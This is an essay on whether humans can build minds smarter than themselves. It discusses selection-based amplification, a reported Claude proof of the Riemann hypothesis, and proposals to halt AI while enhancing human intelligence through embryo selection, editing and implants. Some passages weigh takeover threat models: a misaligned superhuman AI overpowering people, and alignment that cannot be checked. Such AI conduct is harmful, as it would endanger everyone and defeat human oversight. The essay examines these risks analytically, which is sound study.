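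Ashby began by observing that producing answers is easy. He calculated that if a code turns a molecule's left and right turns into symbols, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a well-known trigonometric equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A child doodling at random might write it too, but he isn't a mathematician, because he would write false equations just as readily. As he learns mathematics, he writes fewer equations, but they are the right ones. Ashby therefore saw solving a problem as selecting the right answer from the possible ones.

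Ashby expected critics to say that a machine can only select what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He replied that medieval engineers could have argued just as well that no machine would ever give out more work than a man put in. A stoker gets around this in two stages. He uses a little energy to shovel coal into a furnace, and the coal then releases much more. A designer can do the same with selection. Ashby imagined that he needed a plumber and knew of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a choice between two options, or one bit of information. When his secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, that one-bit choice leads to a 15.6-bit selection (2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000).

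A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a machine produces answers at random, and their quality is distributed like IQ scores, with an average of 100 and about two-thirds between 85 and 115. A judge looks at two answers at a time and keeps the better one. She can tell which is better, but she cannot score an answer or write a good one herself.

| Answers compared | Expected quality of the survivor |
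|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 173 |

A million comparisons at a minute each would take her almost two years without sleep. The amplification comes when she can write down what "better" means and leave the comparing to a machine.

The table also shows that generating more answers is an inefficient way to improve quality, since the last 24 points took a thousand times as many answers. Ashby found a way that takes far fewer trials for some problems. Suppose an answer has a thousand parts, and each part could take any of a hundred forms. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, and no computer could try them all. But if the judge can test each part separately, she needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which at one a second would take a little over a day. This works only to the extent that the parts are independent, and Hillis's complaint about brains was that their parts depend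 on each other. Ashby hoped that real problems would usually fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence.

A more serious weakness of his method is that the judge may be wrong. Suppose the judge in the example has impressions that match the real quality only loosely, with a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Her choice from a million answers will then have an expected quality of about 136 instead of 173. If she is impressed only by a confident style that has nothing to do with quality, she can expect an average answer no matter how many she compares. Ashby's own example has this problem. He imagined asking a machine for a stable society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. A police state could meet all three conditions. The machine can find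 answers that its designer could not, but it is still limited by how well the designer can say what counts as a good one.

### Methods that go past the human level

Selection needs a source of candidates, and a source that only copies human performance might never supply a superhuman one. Chalmers dealt with this in 2010 by distinguishing extendible methods of making a mind from other methods. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it and the improved version yields more intelligent systems.

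Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that the method isn't extendible, because improving it does not produce greater intelligence. Copying a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, has the same limitation, because once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it cleverer. The copy might still help indirectly, since engineers could run it faster or experiment on it. By contrast, Chalmers thought that anyone who reached the human level through programming, machine learning or simulated evolution would probably soon find a way to improve the program, the learning algorithm or the evolutionary process, and so go further.

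Chalmers found it implausible that people's capacity to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level, though he could not rule out this "failure of takeoff". Walsh's own point that human intelligence is nothing special also counts against such a limit. If the human level is just one place on a long spectrum, it would be an odd coincidence for the limit of what people can build to fall there.

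Chalmers also stated Good's argument without relying on a single quantity called intelligence. Take any ability *G*, such as skill at programming. Suppose that people can create a machine with 1.1 times their own *G*, and that the ability to *create* systems with *G* rises at least in proportion to *G* itself, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The first machine can then create a second with at least 1.1 times its own *G*, or 1.1² times the human level, and the *n*th machine has at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level. The 49th machine therefore has more than a hundred times the human level of *G*.

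The two main doubts concern different parts of this calculation. People who think we are not clever enough reject the first number, because they believe the best machine people can make has at most 1.0 times their own ability. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving at it is a reason to doubt the proportionality, because a machine could have much more of an ability and be no better at creating machines that have it. Chalmers considered proportionality the most promising target for critics. He still found it plausible, partly because small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important.

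Walsh objected that machine learning had not been easy to extend, because learning algorithms often reached a plateau on a task and further tweaking did not improve them. Yet in the same paper he credited recent advances in speech and image recognition mainly to larger data sets and deeper networks. Using more data and deeper networks extends a method without requiring a better idea, and AI companies kept doing this for the next decade. Yampolskiy (2017) had raised similar difficulties in *The Singularity May Be Near* a year before Walsh, but still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

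### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 there was a good test of the claim that people cannot make anything that outdoes them. The test involved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a formula called the zeta function. The inputs that make the function equal to zero, called its zeros, control how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it.

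That summer, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The company did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. He wrote that they had worked together for months but that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Golden (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

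No person could have checked the result by reading it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this was probably more Lean than people had ever written.

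*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers verified the proof in a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, so the volunteers knew what a proof would have to establish. Dozens of people built Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step. Two of these programs have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

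Understanding of the proof is coming later than the proof itself. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that he did not understand it yet, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am". Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. Three days later, Claude and researchers at Anthropic posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which also passed all the checks.

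This refutes the claim that nothing can surpass its maker. The engineers who trained Claude had neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to give it nor a method for finding one. Alpöge did take part, and the proof draws on many published theorems, as a defender of the old principle could point out. But those theorems were available to every mathematician, and none of them had found the proof. The case also bears out Ashby's view, since people who could not have found the proof specified what would count as one, and a machine selected it.

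### Where nobody can check the answer cheaply

Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and volunteers verified the proof overnight. Checking it took no insight because the statement was exact and the rules of proof were fixed. Few questions are this easy to check. A drug trial can take years to show whether a treatment works, and the evidence on an economic policy may never be clear, because nobody can rerun the same years in the same country without it. In such fields a machine may produce a better answer than any person's, and people may be unable to tell it from a plausible mistake.

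The design of minds falls somewhere in the middle. Engineers can measure quickly whether a change makes a program run faster. But to find out whether a new training method produces a better model, they may have to train one, which takes a lot of time and compute. Some researchers have begun to test AI systems for research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth the time and compute, though there is still no exact test of good judgement.

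People can sometimes judge abilities well beyond their own by the results. For example, a spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can see who won. But this works only when results arrive reasonably soon and are hard to misread. An AI's advice on how to build its successor might look excellent for a long time before its faults appeared.

The proof is also consistent with Walsh's distinction. Proving a theorem did not by itself make Claude better at proving the next one, just as transcribing Mandarin did not make Deep Speech 2 a faster learner. No one has yet designed a mind, either. Claude's mathematical ability came from training, so its success is not evidence that people could have designed that ability. They may not be clever enough to do so, but they were still able to make a machine that proved a theorem they had been unable to prove.

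## The view that people should become smarter before they build something smarter

The view that people must get smarter first can be a prediction that they will not manage to build a superhuman machine until they do, or advice to wait because they could not yet make one safe. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the prediction but does not weaken the advice.

The prediction, if true, would also require no action, because AI projects would stall until people had caught up. But somebody has to stop the projects if the advice is right, since they won't stall on their own.

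The advice is fairly new. In the early days of computing, people who wanted to raise human intelligence had a more hopeful reason. They expected a person working closely with a computer to think better than either could alone, and they thought this would happen before machines could think for themselves.

### The hopeful version

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described how he had tried in 1957 to track what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, for example, he spent several hours converting the data, because no two experiments measured the noise in the same way. He then saw the answer within a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to attempt by how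 much clerical work it would take.

Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while a computer did the searching, calculating and plotting. If the computer did these tasks instantly, someone who spent 85 per cent of their time on them, as Licklider did, would get through almost seven times as much thinking (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). A person can make that gain only once, because the remaining 15 per cent still goes at the speed of the brain.

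He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and he did not think they would have to wait for people to improve first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much significant thinking alone until 1980, so he allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the period of use might instead last ten years or five hundred.

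Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted the partnership between people and computers to improve itself. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes four things that extend a person's natural abilities: physical tools, language, methods and training. People can redesign all four, and Engelbart doubted that raw intelligence was holding anyone back. In one of his examples, an architect sketches a building on a screen, and the computer works out that one window will reflect the sun at passing drivers between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings.

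Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because it is easy to test whether a program works. His own laboratory also depended on programming, so better tools for programmers would help it make still better tools. He called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan. It was a self-improvement loop like the one Good published three years later, except that it included people. Engelbart thought the gains could match those in travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

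Vinge later argued that extending human minds might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from scratch. The hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, he reasoned, while building a mind would first require finding out what a mind is. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. One project he suggested was letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

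Such teams did well for some years. In *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) cited them as evidence that people would gradually merge with computers, with the machine supplying memory and calculation and the person supplying imagination. Today a human partner adds little to the best chess programs, and AI models find original proofs. Such a partnership lasts only while the person contributes something the machine lacks. Vinge's reasoning also assumed that engineers would have to understand what a mind is before they could make one, but training has let them proceed without that understanding.

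### Why Engelbart's loop did not run away

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used Engelbart as a test case in an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The debate appeared in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools useful for improving each other. The company would keep the improvements to itself, use them to make more, and stop only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

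Engelbart was the closest real example Hanson knew. Engelbart had understood very early that computers would be unusually good at improving computer tools, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

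Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use them. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs should escape this problem if UberTool could not.

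Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools did not help with the difficult part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but had overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, because the software does not help the brain find a good argument. A gain that small does little to speed up the next improvement.

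Yudkowsky was answering Hanson, who had asked in a comment on Yudkowsky's earlier post *Recursion, Magic* whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Hanson had a point, since nobody could design a modern chip without computers that run on older chips. Engelbart's feedback loop did work, but it worked through the whole computer industry, over decades, with millions of people contributing. Engelbart's laboratory made only a tiny part of the progress it depended on. Yudkowsky calculated that if a team produces 1 per cent of the improvements it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a per cent.

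Yudkowsky's explanation would not apply to an AI that did the thinking as well as providing the tools. Hanson's still would, unless the AI could also supply the thousands of small insights. As for people, Yudkowsky wrote that no software had ever turned an average user into an Engelbart, and that anything that could would probably have to rewire the brain.

### The proposal to stop AI and enhance people

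Yudkowsky now defends a plan to do roughly that. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the plan. Soares is his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The world would first shut down the companies racing towards superhuman AI. Biotechnology would then raise some researchers one or two steps above people like Einstein and von Neumann. Large numbers of these researchers would spend years or decades on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people. Nobody would make a superhuman machine until then. Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced researchers to design the machine rather than grow it, which they think requires better brains than people have now.

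They consider this the most promising of several things to do after a shutdown, but are very uncertain whether it would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment can be solved, but they worry that present researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely looks right. Alchemists had the same problem. They felt they were learning how to make gold and were wrong every time. Scientists usually learn the difference by trying things and failing. A few people have needed fewer failures, such as Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence would notice their own rationalisations and expect success only when they were going to succeed.

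This matters so much to them because they think alignment has to work "on the first critical try", as they put it in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. If a superhuman machine has the wrong goals and kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Suppose a safe design depends on ten separate decisions, and one wrong decision ruins it. Researchers who get each decision right 95 per cent of the time will produce a safe design about 60 per cent of the time. If they get each one right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to about 90 per cent. Ordinary engineers with the lower success rate could test the design, find the fault and try again.

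Developers can practise, though, by studying how weaker models misbehave and trying to correct them, so the first superhuman machine need not be their first attempt at alignment. But it would be the first machine able to overpower people, and a method that worked on machines without that ability might fail on this one. How much this practice helps depends on how similar the last safe model is to the first dangerous one, which nobody can measure in advance.

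An improvement of a step or two beyond Einstein may also seem too small to help much. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) himself argued that the distance between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. A superhuman machine could be much further from Einstein than Einstein was from anyone he met. But if Einstein's advantage came from what Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks", small changes to a brain can greatly affect what a person discovers. The enhanced researchers would only need to get the machine's design right before switching it on, not outthink it.

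### Why more intelligence might favour safety

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement would reduce the danger from AI even if it were open to everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine enhancing a carefully chosen team, but Benson-Tilsen assumes open access because he thinks restricting enhancement would be unethical and probably unworkable.

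Benson-Tilsen starts with the reversal test, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this is not a proof. The first step is doubtful, because people who were not intelligent enough to build computers would be in no danger from AI.

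His better argument is that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than running a power station on it. Someone who only wants to make AI more powerful can learn by trial and error, but someone who has to make it safe the first time must rely much more on theory. Greater intelligence should therefore help the person working on safety more.

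Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the case for building superhuman AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing things, people would have less reason to risk building a machine to do it. But companies would still have reasons to build one, because a machine doesn't need twenty years to grow up and they can copy and own it.

He also hopes that more intelligent AI researchers would see the danger in their work sooner, and would find it harder to ignore warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves.

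### Whether AI could do the safety research instead

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve alignment than wait for smarter humans, and AI companies already use AI agents for some alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares take the popularity of this idea as a sign that researchers doubt they can solve the problem themselves. They object that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would already be clever enough to be dangerous. They also argue that since nobody knows what a correct solution looks like, nobody can train an AI to find one or check what it proposes.

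The second objection is stronger. The claim "this machine will remain safe once it is much cleverer than we are" has not been stated exactly, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, so there is no precise statement to check a solution against.

Much of the work on alignment may consist of smaller tasks, such as running experiments or finding faults in an existing model, although the first objection treats it as a single problem that one mind has to solve. People can check many of these tasks. An AI could help a great deal without being dangerous, but people would still have to judge whether the combined work produces a safe machine.

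Enhanced researchers would not remove the problem of checking either. If they said a design was safe, everyone else would have to take their word for it, just as they would an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to trust the enhanced humans because of their values. They argue that people have some ability to tell which other people are kind, and that humans come "pre-aligned", sharing the same basic motivations.

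### Whether enhanced people would keep human values

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer way to reach the singularity, but he decided he could not be sure. One reviewer pointed out to him that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Human beings evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

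According to Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar worried in 2010 that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even if the enhanced people meant well, Agar thought, others would be living under a power they could not understand. Hughes, whom Agar had criticised by name, thinks this is a weak argument against gradual enhancement that is open to all, but a strong one against superhuman AI, because a machine would be far more alien than any enhanced human.

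Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an enhanced researcher would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as anyone else, unlike an AI, even one trained to sound human. They accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced researchers. As precautions, they propose choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives.

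This is a fair reply to the fear that enhanced people would become alien, at least if the enhancement is modest. It is less reassuring about the ordinary human values they would keep, because the people now racing to build superhuman AI also have human brains and emotions.

### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen takes this danger seriously, and his second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, examines how enhancement might make things worse. He distinguishes AI research that scales up proven ideas in huge data centres from research that looks for new ideas. Enhancement would speed up the search for new ideas most, because a lack of brilliant people holds that search back. Governments would also find this kind of research hardest to control. Inspectors can detect a data centre by its chips and energy use, but they would struggle to detect a few people thinking and running experiments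 on ordinary computers.

Greater intelligence might help regulation much less. Passing a law against dangerous research depends mainly on persuading the public and politicians, which may be slow for reasons other than a shortage of clever ideas. Alignment research would speed up, but building a safe superhuman machine probably requires advances in AI capability as well as safety, so less careful projects could still build a superhuman machine first.

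One reader of the essay estimated that there were about 11 million people with an IQ above 145 (later reduced to a few million) and observed that almost none of them were working on the danger from AI. That suggests that intelligence alone does little to make people good at choosing what matters. The reply was that such judgement also depends on other, rarer traits, and that people who have them would achieve much more with a higher IQ. Another reader feared that enhancement would raise IQ but not wisdom, because tests can measure only IQ.

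Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such worries is that judgement, wisdom and persuading a society to change course are also difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should help with them. He may be right in the long run. But a new generation of very clever people could take well-paid jobs in AI before anyone had invented wiser institutions.

### How long the halt would have to last

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't save anyone from an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. It also could not work while the present race continues, because even if AI helped to develop the biotechnology quickly, the enhanced researchers would still need many years to work on alignment, and a rival would not wait for them. They add that people who dislike enhancement can still support the shutdown and argue about the rest later.

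Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, but he thinks speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI is likely to come soon. In *New cause area* he guesses that having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a percentage point. A rough calculation shows how such a figure could arise. Suppose dangerous AI has an even chance of arriving within 15 years, and the chance per year stays constant. The probability that it has not arrived is then about 16 per cent after 40 years and about 10 per cent after 50. Having enhanced people ten years earlier would therefore mean they were available before dangerous AI in about 6 more cases out of 100. If they prevented catastrophe in one of those six, the risk would fall by one percentage point.

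In the other 84 cases out of a hundred, they would arrive too late. The plan therefore depends heavily on a halt, which Vinge doubted anyone could impose. He argued that each advance in automation is so valuable economically and militarily that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Data centres are easier to find than he might have expected, which makes a ban on large training runs more practical than a ban on research. But people could keep looking for ways to do more with less compute, and after a few decades a dangerous training run might fit on hardware that no inspector would notice.

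Enhancing people's intelligence would make this harder to prevent, since some of the enhanced people would probably join the search. The halt would therefore have to last until they arrived, and then hold despite that added difficulty for as long as they needed to solve alignment. Nobody has yet secured a halt of any length.

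## How far and how soon human intelligence could be raised

The enhancement plan requires people more intelligent than anyone alive today. Parents can already buy a form of genetic selection for intelligence, but it adds only a few IQ points. The methods that might add fifty points do not yet work in humans, and nobody has found a treatment that makes healthy adults much more intelligent.

### Choosing among embryos

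In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo at a time to the womb. Before choosing an embryo, the clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Researchers build the score by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and giving each variant a tiny weight. A person's score is the sum of the weights of the variants they carry.

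The method works fairly well for some traits. In *From Genotype to Phenotype*, Raben, Lello and colleagues (2021) reported reasonable predictions of height and found that people with the most extreme scores for some common diseases had five or even ten times the average risk. Two of the four authors worked for Genomic Prediction, a company that screens embryos.

Intelligence is harder to predict, especially among siblings, and a couple's embryos are all siblings. Among unrelated people, a genetic score partly reflects differences between families. For instance, parents who carry variants linked to longer schooling also tend to provide homes that help a child do well in tests. Siblings share a home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help a couple choose between embryos.

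The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is the product of three numbers:

gain = (expected best of *n* draws) × (correlation between score and IQ among siblings) × (spread of IQ among siblings)

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but only about 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points within a family, because siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5.

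The correlation between polygenic scores and cognitive ability is disputed. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, scores can explain up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. In a study of British twins, Selzam and colleagues (2019) found that predictions of cognitive traits were about 60 per cent stronger between families than within them. That would put the correlation among siblings at about 0.2.

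Researchers at one screening company report a much higher figure. In 4,642 sibling pairs, the company's score correlated at 0.36 with results on a 13-question test that takes a few minutes. Such a short test measures ability poorly, so they corrected for its errors and combined the result with a smaller American sample to get about 0.45. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability, not the result of one short test. With ten embryos, the expected gain would be 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7 IQ points.

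| Correlation among siblings | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (estimate for published scores) | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| 0.36 (company's score, uncorrected) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.45 (company's score, corrected) | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.77 (perfect score, if genes explain 60 per cent of differences in IQ) | 9 | 13 | 20 |

More accurate polygenic scores help more than extra embryos. Going from ten embryos to a hundred raises the gain by less than two-thirds, and hardly any couples have even ten. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* covers 310 rounds of IVF that produced 1,722 embryos, an average of between five and six per round, in patients with unusually good prospects. Some transfers also fail, and the couple must then use an embryo with a lower score.

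These figures are averages, and a single family can't rely on them. Even with ten embryos and a correlation of 0.45, the chosen child would be more intelligent than a random sibling only about seven times in ten. The effect on a large population could still be considerable. Among 100,000 children, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, more than 500 would. That could give a country many more good scientists, but it would not produce the researchers more capable than Einstein and von Neumann that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

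Earlier hopes were higher. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu, one of Raben's co-authors, expected that choosing among ten or so embryos could add a full standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, which is more than even the perfect score in the table would give. He made a better guess about timing, that useful prediction of cognitive ability might take about a decade.

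### What companies sell and what geneticists object to

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, offers predictions of intelligence along with height, eye colour and about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

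The 14.3-point figure is about twice the gain in the worked example, probably because it compares the best embryo with the worst instead of with the average. The highest of ten draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. If 14.3 points is the gap between the top and bottom embryos, the top one is only about 7 points better than average. The average is the right comparison because a couple could expect an average embryo without the test. The claim also requires a correlation of about 0.44 between predicted and actual intelligence among siblings, which is close to the highest anyone has reported.

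Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. One technical objection is that researchers have built most scores from the DNA of people with European ancestry, and the predictions are weaker for everyone else. Another is that a variant that raises test scores may also affect other traits, including the risk of mental illness. The company with the correlation of 0.45 looked for such harmful side effects and found mostly beneficial associations. But it keeps its method for calculating the score secret, so outsiders can't fully verify how well the score predicts.

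Other critics would object even if the scores were perfect. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that firms such as Herasight press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

### Editing embryos and making eggs from stem cells

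Editing could in principle add any known variant to an embryo, whereas selection is limited to the embryos two parents produce. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited a single gene in twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Editing for intelligence would be far more demanding, because each common variant has a small effect. If an edit added a fifth of an IQ point on average, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Current editing tools sometimes damage DNA, and in some experiments embryos lost all or part of a chromosome after a single cut.

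Many countries also prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies did so, five of them with possible exceptions. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. In 2025, three international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

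Benson-Tilsen puts more hope in repeated selection. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes doing the rounds of selection in a dish, without a birth between them.

1. Scientists turn stem cells into cells that divide the way eggs and sperm do, each ending up with a random half of the original DNA.
2. They read the DNA of many such cells and keep those with the best scores.
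3. They combine the winners into new stem cells, and repeat the process.
4. After several rounds, they make an embryo from the result.

Benson-Tilsen estimates very roughly that this could raise a score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for about $100,000. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of about 0.35, so raising it by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by more than three, or about 50 points. But he takes that correlation from the general population. The sibling correlation of 0.2 would give a gain of 30 points, and a correlation of 0.45 would give nearly 70.

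All of these figures assume that the effects of the variants keep adding up far beyond anything in nature. Some evidence suggests that they do within the normal range. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, polygenic scores predicted outcomes equally well across their whole range, and people who scored three standard deviations above average were about one to two above average on adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Nobody alive has a score ten standard deviations above average, so the assumption can't be checked that far out. Benson-Tilsen originally aimed for seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205, but now speaks of a target nearer 175.

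The biology is further along in mice than in people. Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan has made mouse eggs from stem cells, and in 2023 it reported pups with two fathers, though only seven were born from 630 embryos. In people, a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to shed half their chromosomes. The team reported in 2025 that it had made and fertilised 82 such eggs, but only about 9 per cent developed for six days, and the chromosomes were abnormal. The researchers expected to need at least another decade before trying the method in patients.

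Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry a particular pattern of marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may die or develop badly. He describes this problem as unsolved. Even a reliable method would need long safety trials, since some kinds of harm might appear only years after birth.

### Changing an adult brain

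Raising the intelligence of adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing adults' brain cells might raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best. No trial has tested this, and there are good reasons to expect a much smaller gain. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing, and editing them later can't rebuild its wiring. The edits would also fail to reach many cells.

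Getting gene-editing tools into the brain is a serious problem by itself. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease with an editing tool made for him, which they packed into tiny particles of fat. The liver takes up such particles easily, but a barrier between the blood and the brain keeps most of them out.

Drugs reach the brain easily, but they have been disappointing as a way to raise intelligence. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people common stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable sets of items that fit within a weight limit. People on the drugs tried harder, but the quality of their effort fell.

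Brain implants have had impressive results in patients. Card and colleagues (2024) implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who had nearly lost his speech to motor neurone disease. A computer turned his neural activity into words with about 97 per cent accuracy, and he could converse at around 32 words a minute. This transformed his ability to communicate, although healthy people speak several times faster. The implant did not change his thinking.

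The closest work to cognitive enhancement has been on memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) used electrodes to record patterns of activity in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, while epilepsy patients memorised images. When the researchers played each patient's own successful patterns back through the electrodes, memory improved by about 35 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, and it is easier to strengthen a known signal in a damaged brain than to make a healthy brain work better than any has before.

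Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with difficult thinking, because nobody knows how to write a program that does something useful with neurons' signals. He prefers the idea of linking distant parts of the brain to each other, since neurons might learn to use the extra connections. He guesses this would need more than a million connections. Present implants have fewer than ten thousand and kill more neurons than they record.

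### Whether people think better with AI

The tools Engelbart had in mind need no surgery, and AI is by far the most powerful of them. Controlled experiments show that it can help people work better. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40 per cent faster, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a larger trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it produced much better work. On a problem chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without AI.

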